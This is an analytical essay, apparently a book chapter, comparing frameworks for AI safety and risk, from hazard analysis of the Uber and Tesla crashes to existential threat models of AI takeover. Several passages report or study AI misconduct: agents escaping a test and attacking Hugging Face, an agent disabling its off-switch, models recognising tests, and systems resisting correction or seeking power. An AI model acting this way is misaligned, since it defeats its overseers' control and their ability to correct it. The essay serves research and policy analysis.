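Mathematically, the designer creates the safety reserve by choosing the model *h* that minimizes the largest possible value of *R*(*h*, *θ*)/*R*\*(*θ*), where *θ* is the unknown conditions of use, *R*(*h*, *θ*) is the model's expected loss in those conditions, and *R*\*(*θ*) is the lowest loss any model could achieve there. For example, a model for detecting pneumonia may go to a city hospital, where the best possible model would miss 2 cases in 100, or to a rural one, where the best would miss 6. Model A misses 2 in the city and 18 in the rural hospital, while model B misses 4 and 9. If nine-tenths of the training data come from the city,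 A averages 3.6 misses and B 4.5, so ordinary training would produce A. But A could miss three times as many cases as the best possible model, and B at most twice as many, so a designer who wants a reserve picks B, even though it misses almost one more case per 100 on the training data.

Safe failure requires a model to recognise doubtful cases, and many classifiers can miss them. These classifiers treat a case as doubtful when it lies close to the boundary between two answers. Where there were no training examples, the position of the boundary is little more than a guess, so a model can be confident about a case far from it for no good reason. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore want a person to examine any case with a rare combination of features. In an IBM project to predict which employees would resign, they met one such case, an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion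 and resembled nobody else in the data. The team also insisted on rules that people could read, and so noticed that some of the best predictors came from contracts tying staff to IBM for a fixed period after it bought their company. Those predictors would stop working when the contracts ran out.

Most of this scheme concerns what a model does with unfamiliar data, so it is easy to translate into the training lists. The main difference is that it sorts problems by remedy, and some remedies, such as audits and warnings, lie outside the model.

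### Leveson's hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, starts further from the model. She treats an accident as a loss of control over a process, in which the person or machine in charge gave the wrong command or failed to give the right one. The process may be as simple as operating a valve, so she does not mean the "loss of control" that worries writers on existential risk. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in four steps.

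1. The analysts decide which losses to prevent, such as deaths or a wrecked spacecraft. They draw the boundary of the system and list the hazards within it that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom. According to VTT, a Finnish research centre, those with more power stand nearer the top. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up.
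3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it, withholds it, gives it at the wrong moment or stops it too soon.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

For the lander, the unsafe action is switching off the thruster while the craft is in the air. In the loss scenario, vibration produces misleading feedback and the computer incorrectly registers a landing. Engineers could then require a second sign of landing, such as an altitude reading, before the computer switches off the thruster.

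Varshney's definition makes probability central, but STPA needs no probabilities. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to prefer STPA: organisations often multiply together the small failure rates that manufacturers claim for their components, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. The drawback is that an engineer with a limited budget can't tell from STPA's long list of scenarios which to fix first.

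### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing how it classified her, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*. A car travelling at 39 miles an hour, the speed of the impact, covers almost 100 metres in that time. Uber had not designed the system's braking to avoid an imminent collision, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were switched off.

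A human operator sat behind the wheel as a backup. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that she had been looking down towards her mobile phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) treats the crash as a case of safe exploration, one of the problems on the 2016 list. Uber was driving on public roads to collect data for future software, at other people's risk. The label fits only loosely, because a robot that explores tries an action to see what happens. This car was just driving, and Uber meant to learn from the records afterwards, so any exploration was done by the company rather than the car.

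STPA gives a longer account. The loss is the death of a road user, and the hazard is a car heading for a person with too little room to stop. The remaining steps would produce something like this:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Does not brake for a person ahead | Its classification of her keeps changing |
| Operator | Does not brake or steer in time | She is looking at her phone |
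| Uber's engineers | Switch off the Volvo's emergency braking | They count on the operator to step in |
| Uber's managers | Do not correct inattentive operators | They can review operators' behaviour but rarely do |
| Public authorities | Allow road tests without reviewing them first | There are no federal standards for such systems |

Only the top row concerns a fault in the model. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to Uber's safety culture. It also faulted Arizona's oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe concentrate on the managers, and write that the NTSB declared the official cause to be Uber's "inadequate safety culture". That differs a little from the NTSB's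 finding, but their broader point still holds, because the agency's statement of causes doesn't mention the recognition software.

Kroll and colleagues point out that prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. They describe her as a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. The description is only partly fair, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to *plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* in Bus & Motorcoach News. She had some control, but her job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help, which people do badly.

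"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses human oversight as a protection during exploration, but notes that a learning system might take too many actions for a person to check, or take them too fast. In the Tempe crash, oversight failed even though the safety driver had only one action to check and several seconds to do it.

The two classifications are compatible. Uber was exploring unsafely because of the way it managed safety. Either better recognition software or an operator who was watching the road would have saved Herzberg. The argument for the wider finding is that the software will eventually encounter something else it cannot recognise, and unless managers check on the operators, one of them may again be looking at a phone.

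### A white truck, a film contest and a cancer adviser

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Varshney and Alemzadeh, who wrongly report that the truck driver died, treat the crash as a rare event outside the system's experience. The tall, white truck was against a bright sky, and the death was the first known in over 130 million miles. Raji and Dobbe instead follow the NTSB's finding that the driver relied too heavily on the automation. He could have taken over at any time, but Tesla checked on drivers by monitoring how they handled the steering wheel, which did not keep them engaged.

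Both accounts are true, but they suggest different fixes. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss backup arrangements in which a car returns full control to the driver when it detects trouble. In Florida the system detected nothing, and the driver was not ready.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect comes from Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Customers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies often know about such harms and accept them because the people harmed have less power. Here they disagree with the 2016 list, which assumes a well-meaning designer. They also count harms done in building a system, such as badly paid workers having to label disturbing images.

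Raji and Dobbe use IBM's Watson as an example of scalable oversight, the problem of costly checks. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version meant to advise on treatment. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson worked from official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the project closed without any doctor trusting it with actual patients. Raji and Dobbe also describe a cancer drug from 2018 that regulators approved on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote their guidelines, but four cases would not change Watson's recommendations. The drug example shows a weakness of learning from large numbers, but it cannot explain why the Houston project ended, because the break with IBM had already been reported in 2017.

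Watson in Houston was unreliable but safe by the engineers' definitions. It fell short of the standard the hospital wanted, but the doctors' distrust kept it away from patients.

Raji and Dobbe picked cases that seemed to fit the problems they were examining, and called their short workshop paper an initial investigation. A few chosen cases can show that the 2016 vocabulary leaves out important causes, but measuring how often it does so would require a sample of incidents that weren't picked to fit those problems.

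Kroll and colleagues draw on a longer record of disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They sort hazards by six organisational habits: underestimating risk, rewarding growth over care, constantly rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe whole, and pushing responsibility down to operators. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, the risk department's test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The department changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.

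One of their AI cases shows how the two kinds of list classify the same event differently. An American healthcare model used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. On a training list, this would be a wrong objective. Kroll and colleagues call it poor risk perception, because the developers were worried about bias but did not notice that their choice of measure had hidden it.

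They chose the disasters with hindsight, which weakens their evidence. Many firms are always in a hurry and dislike bad news, and most of them never cause a catastrophe. To show that these habits are dangerous, researchers would also need to count how often they occur in organisations where nothing went wrong.

### Is safe general-purpose AI a contradiction?

Dobbe responded in February 2025 to the first International AI Safety Report, published the week before. The report's glossary defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe objects that this defines reliability, because outputs belong to a model. The glossary also defines a "system" as models plus software such as filters and interfaces, without the people who use them. This definition excludes training requirements, work rules and bans from the remedies considered. Dobbe acknowledges that the report recommends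 system safety approaches in one place, but notes that the executive summary omits them.

Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and he gives a conceptual reason and an engineering one. First, safety is a property of a system in a particular setting, and a general-purpose model has no particular setting, so nobody can say that the model by itself is safe. Second, steel and concrete limit what a builder can attempt, but software has no such limits, and designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do, or even what it should not do. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case because its developers cannot explain its inner workings and add more software to filter its output.

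The conceptual part of the argument supports a weaker claim than the one in the heading. If a bare model is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it, calling it safe is premature but not contradictory. Mains electricity is also general-purpose, and people live with it because fuses and standard plugs limit what can go wrong, whatever they connect. The engineering part is stronger, because electricians know what a current will do and nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model. Dobbe's own answer to whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe is "In some ways, yes", and his modest practical advice is that people in safety-critical work should often use a simpler model built for the task.

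Hazard analysis begins with a system and the losses to prevent. A hospital can start there, but a company developing a general-purpose model cannot, because it does not know who will use the model or for what. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore sorts severe risks by what a model can do. Once a model reaches a "High" threshold, the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before release. At a "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

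Some harms also occur before a system has any users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. Waiting for a defined use before assessing risks would leave that period uncovered. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing much of the risk management work before the final training run.

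This reply is a good answer to the claim that developers should do nothing until they know how a model will be used, but it weakens the case for hazard analysis less than it seems to. A training run is itself a system in a definite setting, with computers, staff, network connections and somebody who can stop it. Engineers can draw its control structure as they would for a chemical plant. Tests of a model's abilities and analyses of particular uses then cover different stages, and a hospital that installs the finished model still has to do its own analysis.

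### Safety cases

OpenAI has begun to treat training in this way. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about a system's risks, and other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds new complexity.

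OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the safeguards by stage. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When its staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and after public release it adds protection against misuse. Frontier training runs now have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In Leveson's terms, the halt is a control action with a known delay. Whether it is fast enough depends on what an agent could do in 35 seconds, which analysts would have to describe in the loss scenarios.

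Kroll and colleagues see value in such arguments, provided that someone has real power to challenge them. In experiments on teams, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the dissent as a formality. Engineers who repeatedly warned about the cold could not stop the Challenger launch. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee reviews the decisions. The company therefore judges the safety of work it wants to continue.

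An outside judge helps only if the safety argument covers the right system. To support its claims about the 737 MAX 8, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

Kroll and colleagues also offer a more encouraging precedent. Large internet companies employ engineers to keep their services running, under a discipline called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and when a service exceeds that amount, they postpone new features. Leaders can usually overrule the engineers, but the process deliberately makes this difficult. Kroll and colleagues concede that the comparison has limits, because site reliability engineering accepts some failure, while safety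 engineering tries to avoid defined losses altogether. Internet companies also lose money when their services are down, which gives them a reason to keep to the agreed limit. A laboratory in a race may lack such a reason.

### A component that may act strategically

A harder objection to Dobbe is that engineers developed their methods for components such as valves, which behave the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, and an AI model may not. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines two older theories of accidents with principles from AI safety, which it adds to cover the particular risks of greater intelligence. According to normal accident theory, complex, tightly connected systems will inevitably have accidents. High reliability theory concerns organisations that go for long periods without them. There was little evidence of the risks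 of greater intelligence in the incidents recorded at the time. Of 92 incidents in a public database, Williams and Yampolskiy found only two in which one could regard the AI itself as a malicious agent, a video-game opponent that exploited a bug and a set of Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits.

In a more serious example, OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills fully. Nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

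One common way of calculating risk doesn't work for agents that search for gaps. Suppose three barriers each fail once in a hundred tries. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in a million tries. But an agent that gets through one barrier, keeps its position and starts on the next will need only about three hundred tries on average.

This is a strong objection to multiplying failure rates, but Leveson's followers already reject that practice. Analysts using STPA work out how an unsafe action could happen, however unlikely it seems, and Thomas (2020), an earlier version of Thomas's slides, treats both security and safety as control problems. An analyst can list "the agent leaves its isolated environment" as an unsafe action. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea that AI needs its own theory of safety. In their view, unexpected behaviour in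 a complex system is a kind of surprise engineers have met before, and is not by itself evidence of a new ability.

They may be right about the Hugging Face attack, in which people had lowered the safeguards and trusted a boundary that did not hold. Feedback is a harder problem. The lander's false signal had a physical cause, and engineers could find it by unfolding a leg on a test bench. If a model can recognise a test, as Kumarage and colleagues suspect of newer ones, more testing will not necessarily expose what it does in real use. The analyst can write down that scenario too, but preventing it requires controls that do not rely on how the model behaves when observed. How many such controls a laboratory needs is a factual question about how well models can recognise tests and how often they exploit that ability.

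## Irreversible loss of control

Hazard analysis can start from any loss that an organisation wants to prevent. Writers on existential risk start only from irreversible losses and classify the ways AI might lead to them. Many of these ways involve a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

### Correcting the first version

In their 2014 agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein ask how designers can build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how they can state beneficial goals formally, and how they can make sure that the agent cooperates while they improve it, since the first version is bound to contain mistakes. Critch and Krueger quote these three questions in full.

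The questions about reliability and goals would fit easily into the training lists, under robustness and specification. Even the question about cooperation has a counterpart in the gridworld agent that disabled its off-switch. But the gridworld researchers could always start another episode, whereas Soares and Fallenstein had in mind an agent whose makers might get no further attempts. If such an agent resists correction, a badly stated goal or an unreliable part that people could otherwise repair could become permanent.

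### Prepotence

Many writers in this community build their arguments on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Critch and Krueger instead define *prepotent* AI, because a system could be dangerous without all of those abilities. A technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

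Some researchers describe several abilities that might be enough for an AI system to cause an irreversible loss of control. A system might outperform the world's scientists and engineers at independent research. It might copy itself and use up resources faster than people could respond, just as a virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it. Or it might persuade nations to hand over their resources.

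A prepotent AI is unstoppable but not necessarily deadly. Critch and Krueger call it misaligned only if it creates conditions in which the human species cannot survive. In what they call the human fragility argument, they reason that a prepotent system built without any effort to protect people would probably create such conditions. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work on the seabed or on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would, if they continued for long enough, remove something that people need.

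The comparison with a random planet is the argument's weak point, because nobody picks an AI system at random. Companies build systems for human customers and discard many that behave badly. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but don't try to estimate how much would be enough. The argument is a good reason to demand evidence before anybody deploys such a system, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is.

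### Two tiers of scenarios

Critch and Krueger use a series of questions about the developers of a misaligned prepotent system to classify the ways someone might deploy it. Each question applies only to the cases left over from the earlier ones, so the resulting "Tier 1" scenarios cover every case.

1. Was no single team mainly responsible for the system? If so, this is uncoordinated development.
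2. If one team was responsible, did it fail to see that the system was or would become prepotent?
3. If it saw that, did it fail to see that the system was misaligned?
4. If it knew both, did the deployment happen against its wishes, for instance through an accident or a theft?
5. If not, the team allowed the deployment, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

"Tier 2" consists of social conditions that make these events more likely: development races, the economic displacement of people by machines, the decline of human abilities through dependence on AI, and obstacles to discussing existential risk sensibly. The list is not meant to be complete.

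The irreversible outcome therefore determines only what is on the list. Tier 1 is sorted by cause, according to what developers knew and wanted.

In one of their examples, economic displacement (Tier 2) can lead to uncoordinated development (Tier 1). Companies run entirely by AI take over finance and supply chains, then mining and oil drilling, and eventually trade mostly with one another. People would then have nothing left to bargain with, and the machine economy could become prepotent even though nobody had decided to build it.

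### From one system to many

The twenty-nine research directions are arranged in a grid. The rows show how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it, and an institution that acts as a unit can count as one person. The columns show the abilities people need. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction means telling it what to do, and control means keeping or regaining command when comprehension and instruction fail.

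| Who delegates to what | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one system | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| One person, many systems | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Many people, one system | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Many people, many systems | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The top row has twelve of the directions, but this count is little guide to priorities, because Critch and Krueger list each direction only once, in the earliest cell where it would help. For example, they list making a model's workings transparent in the cell for one person and one system, although a committee would need it too.

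Some research directions conflict. One aims to keep a committee's deliberations private from the powerful system it oversees, because the committee may need to discuss shutting the system down without the system finding out. Another aims to teach a system to model a committee's deliberations so that it can serve the committee better. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the two aims are opposed and leave reconciling them as an open problem.

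They consider the lower rows urgent because of their "multiplicity thesis", which holds that once one person can successfully delegate to one powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it and rivals will copy it. The world could soon contain many such systems, serving many people, before anyone has studied how the systems interact. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, competing trading algorithms caused a sudden fall in the American stock market that none of their owners had intended.

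The Montreal Protocol may be a reason for optimism. In 1987, countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. Critch and Krueger mention this precedent but do not predict whether AI would follow it. They recommend preparing anyway, because a society that went extinct could not learn from the experience as it could from a crash.

This is a substantive disagreement with lists that cover only a single system. If ordinary politics can manage the interactions between AI systems once each one obeys its owner, the main technical task is making each system obey. If it can't, success at that task could make matters worse by encouraging companies to deploy powerful systems before anyone understands how they behave together.

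### Five agendas and their silence

Critch and Krueger found no direct discussion of existential risk in five earlier agendas: MIRI's agendas of 2014 and 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the reward-modelling agenda of 2018, and a 2015 list of research priorities by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues. The authors may not have shared the concern, or they may have shared it but left it out to avoid putting off their readers.

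The texts give some support to both explanations. The 2018 agenda does not discuss global catastrophe, even one short of extinction, and Amodei and colleagues deliberately kept to ordinary accidents. But MIRI's 2014 agenda warns of "catastrophic damage", its 2016 agenda cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in its introduction, and Russell and colleagues consider the risk of losing control of future systems.

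The overlap in authorship is better evidence. Critch co-wrote MIRI's 2016 agenda and Krueger co-wrote the one on reward modelling, and both later wrote a long report about human extinction. Unless they became concerned about extinction only shortly before writing it, they did not leave the subject out of the earlier agendas for lack of concern. Critch also thanks Nate Soares, Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Stuart Russell, each of whom co-wrote one of the earlier agendas, for conversations about existential risk from AI that each lasted at least three hours. This is weaker evidence than co-authorship, because a sceptic could have such a conversation and remain unconvinced.

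Critch and Krueger suggest several reasons why researchers avoided writing about existential risk. Computer scientists did not usually write about the harm their work might do. The public knew the idea from science fiction, which deterred some academics. Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to explain. AI Impacts includes *Concrete Problems* among the fourteen sources in its map of arguments about existential risk, so at least some readers concerned with that risk thought the paper was about it.

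For the MIRI agendas, the much more convincing explanation is that their authors were writing for a wider audience. *Concrete Problems* is harder to judge because it had six authors. Some may have worried about extinction and others about problems with cleaning robots, but a joint paper shows only what all six were willing to publish.

Tact about existential risk has a drawback by Critch and Krueger's own account, because they list poor discussion of that risk as one of their Tier 2 conditions. They include alarmism under the same heading, since people who hear too many false warnings stop listening.

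### One worry, several arguments

People fear an irreversible loss of control for different reasons. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) gives at least six arguments, and a person could believe any one of them and reject the rest. An advanced AI might pursue a goal without limit. Developers might be unable to give it the goal they intended. Companies might reach advanced AI by scaling up current methods before anyone has made them safe. People might be unsafe if they had enough power in strange enough circumstances. Careless or malicious people might misuse the technology. Finally, the effects of AI might be so large that they deserve study, particularly if humans become the second most intelligent species.

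Ngo worried that a field which keeps its conclusion while changing its reasons may be rationalising. In the field's defence, he argued that people in the 1930s could have had several reasons to fear atomic weapons, some of them silly in hindsight, and still have been right to be afraid.

Ngo later decided that the points about limitless goals, failed instructions, present methods and a second species were parts of one argument. This mostly regrouped them, because he could merge them without giving up any of their claims. He also stopped regarding the unreliability of people with power as an AI safety problem, which narrowed the subject. In a later talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he proposed abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment, a distinction he said all the other speakers at the event accepted.

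*Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compares published accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. It classifies them by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The technical cause may be specification gaming, where training rewards the wrong behaviour, or goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The catastrophe may come from a system that seeks power for its own ends, or from the interaction of many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

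Five of the accounts fell in the same cell, which combines technical causes with a power-seeking system. The team concluded that researchers might agree more than their arguments with one another suggest. But the sample probably made the agreement look greater than it was, because the team concentrated on popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical. The sample was unlikely to include anyone who thought the danger lay in politics or economics.

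A shared cell can also hide large differences in probability. One of the five accounts, by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six claims:

- it will become possible and affordable to build systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over people would bring them
- there will be strong incentives to build them
- safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive
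- some of the unsafe systems will seek power and do great damage
- this will grow until humanity has permanently lost power
- the result will be an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith estimated each probability assuming that the earlier claims are true, so he could multiply them to get about 5 per cent by 2070. He gave the first claim 65 per cent, so the probability of the other five all being true, given the first, is about 8 per cent.

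The DeepMind team suspected that this method gives answers that are too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives each of the six claims 99 per cent gets 94 per cent overall, but lowering each to 90 per cent out of caution brings the result down to 53 per cent. The six claims also leave out other routes to the same outcome, for which Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points. Two people could accept every step of his list as a description of the danger and still disagree about whether it is a remote possibility or the most likely future.

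### Slow routes to the same end

All of these accounts allow for a takeover at an identifiable moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have hijacked large numbers of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario involves no superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh concludes that it is a mistake to separate social risks from existential ones, since manipulation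 and surveillance can be steps towards catastrophe.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the world's economies recovered from it, and the objection is about recovery. Her scenario better supports the claim that small harms can add up to a catastrophe than the claim that the catastrophe would be permanent. She allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis that covers only catastrophic risk.

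*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that involves no collapse. It begins by arguing that institutions now serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century.

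If AI systems do people's work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to hand it over, and those that refuse will fall behind. Institutions will then have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. This is a structural risk because the harm would arise from the incentives on everyone together, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

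Remedies in one area can cause problems in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people will be able to eat, but they will depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

These two slow routes need different remedies. Better defences and spare capacity could save the society Kasirzadeh describes, but they would do little for people who had lost their influence over a society that worked smoothly. Defences provided by AI systems might even speed up that loss of influence.

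Researchers also differ over values here. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot afford necessities, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay comfortable but have little say in what happens. They regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential. Critch and Krueger leave such futures off their list, partly to avoid debating which futures fall short of that potential.

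In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique, Jedlička (2026) doubts that a slow decline would run its course. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back. People respond to what they believe is coming, as depositors do when a rumour empties a sound bank, so fear of AI could itself produce political movements and conflicts that redirect events.

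Jedlička overstates the omission a little. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and opinion, while states with automated police could prevent protests. But he is right that resistance mostly fails in their account. A slow process gives opponents time that a sudden takeover would not. Whether they use it depends on noticing what is happening before they lose their bargaining power, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues want somebody to measure AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions.

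### Why permanence might be a dividing line

Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, including Elaine Herzberg's in a traffic accident. The existential-risk lists must therefore rely on something more specific than permanence to put certain losses in a separate class. The argument for doing so has five premises.

1. Societies usually make a technology safe by correcting mistakes after they happen.
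2. AI could remove humanity's ability to correct mistakes.
3. After that there would be no second attempt, so the precautions would have to work in advance.
4. Precautions that are good enough for correctable mistakes may not be good enough for this one.
5. The loss would include everything that later generations might have had, so even a small chance of it matters a great deal.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. If people can recover, they should expect about one such accident in a century, and they can learn from it to make the next one less likely. If they cannot recover, the chance that an accident ends their prospects within the century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, they would have to hold the yearly chance to about one in ten thousand, without ever having seen such an accident.

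Critch and Krueger illustrate the fourth premise with the off-switch. Turning off a faulty machine works well until the machine runs the food supply or can stop people from reaching the switch. A laboratory that has turned off a hundred simple systems may be too confident that this will work on the next one.

Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about learning from experience. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he expects people to see problems coming and work on them before AI systems can take over, though he accepts some risk that solutions will stop working once a takeover becomes possible. His view weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it, because experience with earlier problems helps only as far as a real takeover resembles them. In Paul Christiano's account, one of the five in the DeepMind review,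 people might fail to act on that experience even if they understand it. For example, an AI-run company might steal the money it manages, and people might learn exactly what went wrong but depend too heavily on such systems to give them up.

The fifth premise is a value judgement. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today can reject it and still fear extinction, because extinction would kill those people. But they will have less reason to rank extinction above every other large disaster.

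Most critics who call the subject speculative attack the second premise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* says that writers mostly describe extinction risks in "comparatively vague" terms, without giving the steps that would lead from present systems to the disaster. The DeepMind team made similar criticisms of accounts it broadly agreed with, saying that Carlsmith does not explain how developers would arrive at the dangerous systems and that Christiano does not specify which systems would fail or how.

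Part of the vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can collect statistics on an event that leaves no survivors. But this is true only of the final step. Researchers can test for earlier steps, such as whether models resist shutdown or hide their abilities, and a theory that predicted such behaviour would lose credibility if it never appeared. The objection is therefore a good reason for low confidence in any particular probability, but not for classifying a permanent loss with recoverable ones.

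Gradual harm is harder to place on either side of the dividing line, but separating permanence from speed helps. The flash crash was sudden, and the market recovered. Gradual disempowerment would be slow and, in Kulveit and colleagues' phrase, "effectively irreversible". A slow process can still pass a point of no return, possibly without anyone noticing.

The word "effectively" raises a further difficulty, because people might be able to reverse a loss of control and still never do so. Under Critch and Krueger's definition, a technology is prepotent only if people could not stop it even by unanimous agreement. If every government could still switch off its automated army and tax office, but none dared to go first, these systems might run forever. They would not be prepotent, because people could stop them by unanimous agreement. Critch and Krueger note a related case, in which humanity could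 prevent its extinction at every stage but never does. They say this case may be very important, but they set it aside.

If a list counts a loss of control as irreversible only when reversing it is physically impossible, the category has a fairly clear boundary but leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If the list also counts losses that people could reverse but never will, anyone applying it has to forecast how well people will cooperate. Optimists can cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence, and pessimists can cite the arms race.

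## Accident, misuse and structural harm

The same irreversible loss could have different causes. Criminals might steal a dangerous model, its makers might misjudge it, or rival governments might rush it into use before anyone had tested it. A state can jail criminals but has to bargain with rival governments, so most lists written for policymakers classify harm by who or what causes it.

### The case for a third category

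An accident is harm that neither the designer nor the user intended, such as a crash caused by a self-driving car misreading the road. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system, such as fraud using a faked voice. By 2019, this had become the usual way to divide AI risks. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a great deal because it focuses on the last step before the harm. Someone who looks only at that step will think of remedies such as ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

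Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single faulty system or ill-intentioned user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example is the railway. On one account of the First World War, interlocking timetables meant that a European government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute this account, but the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them.

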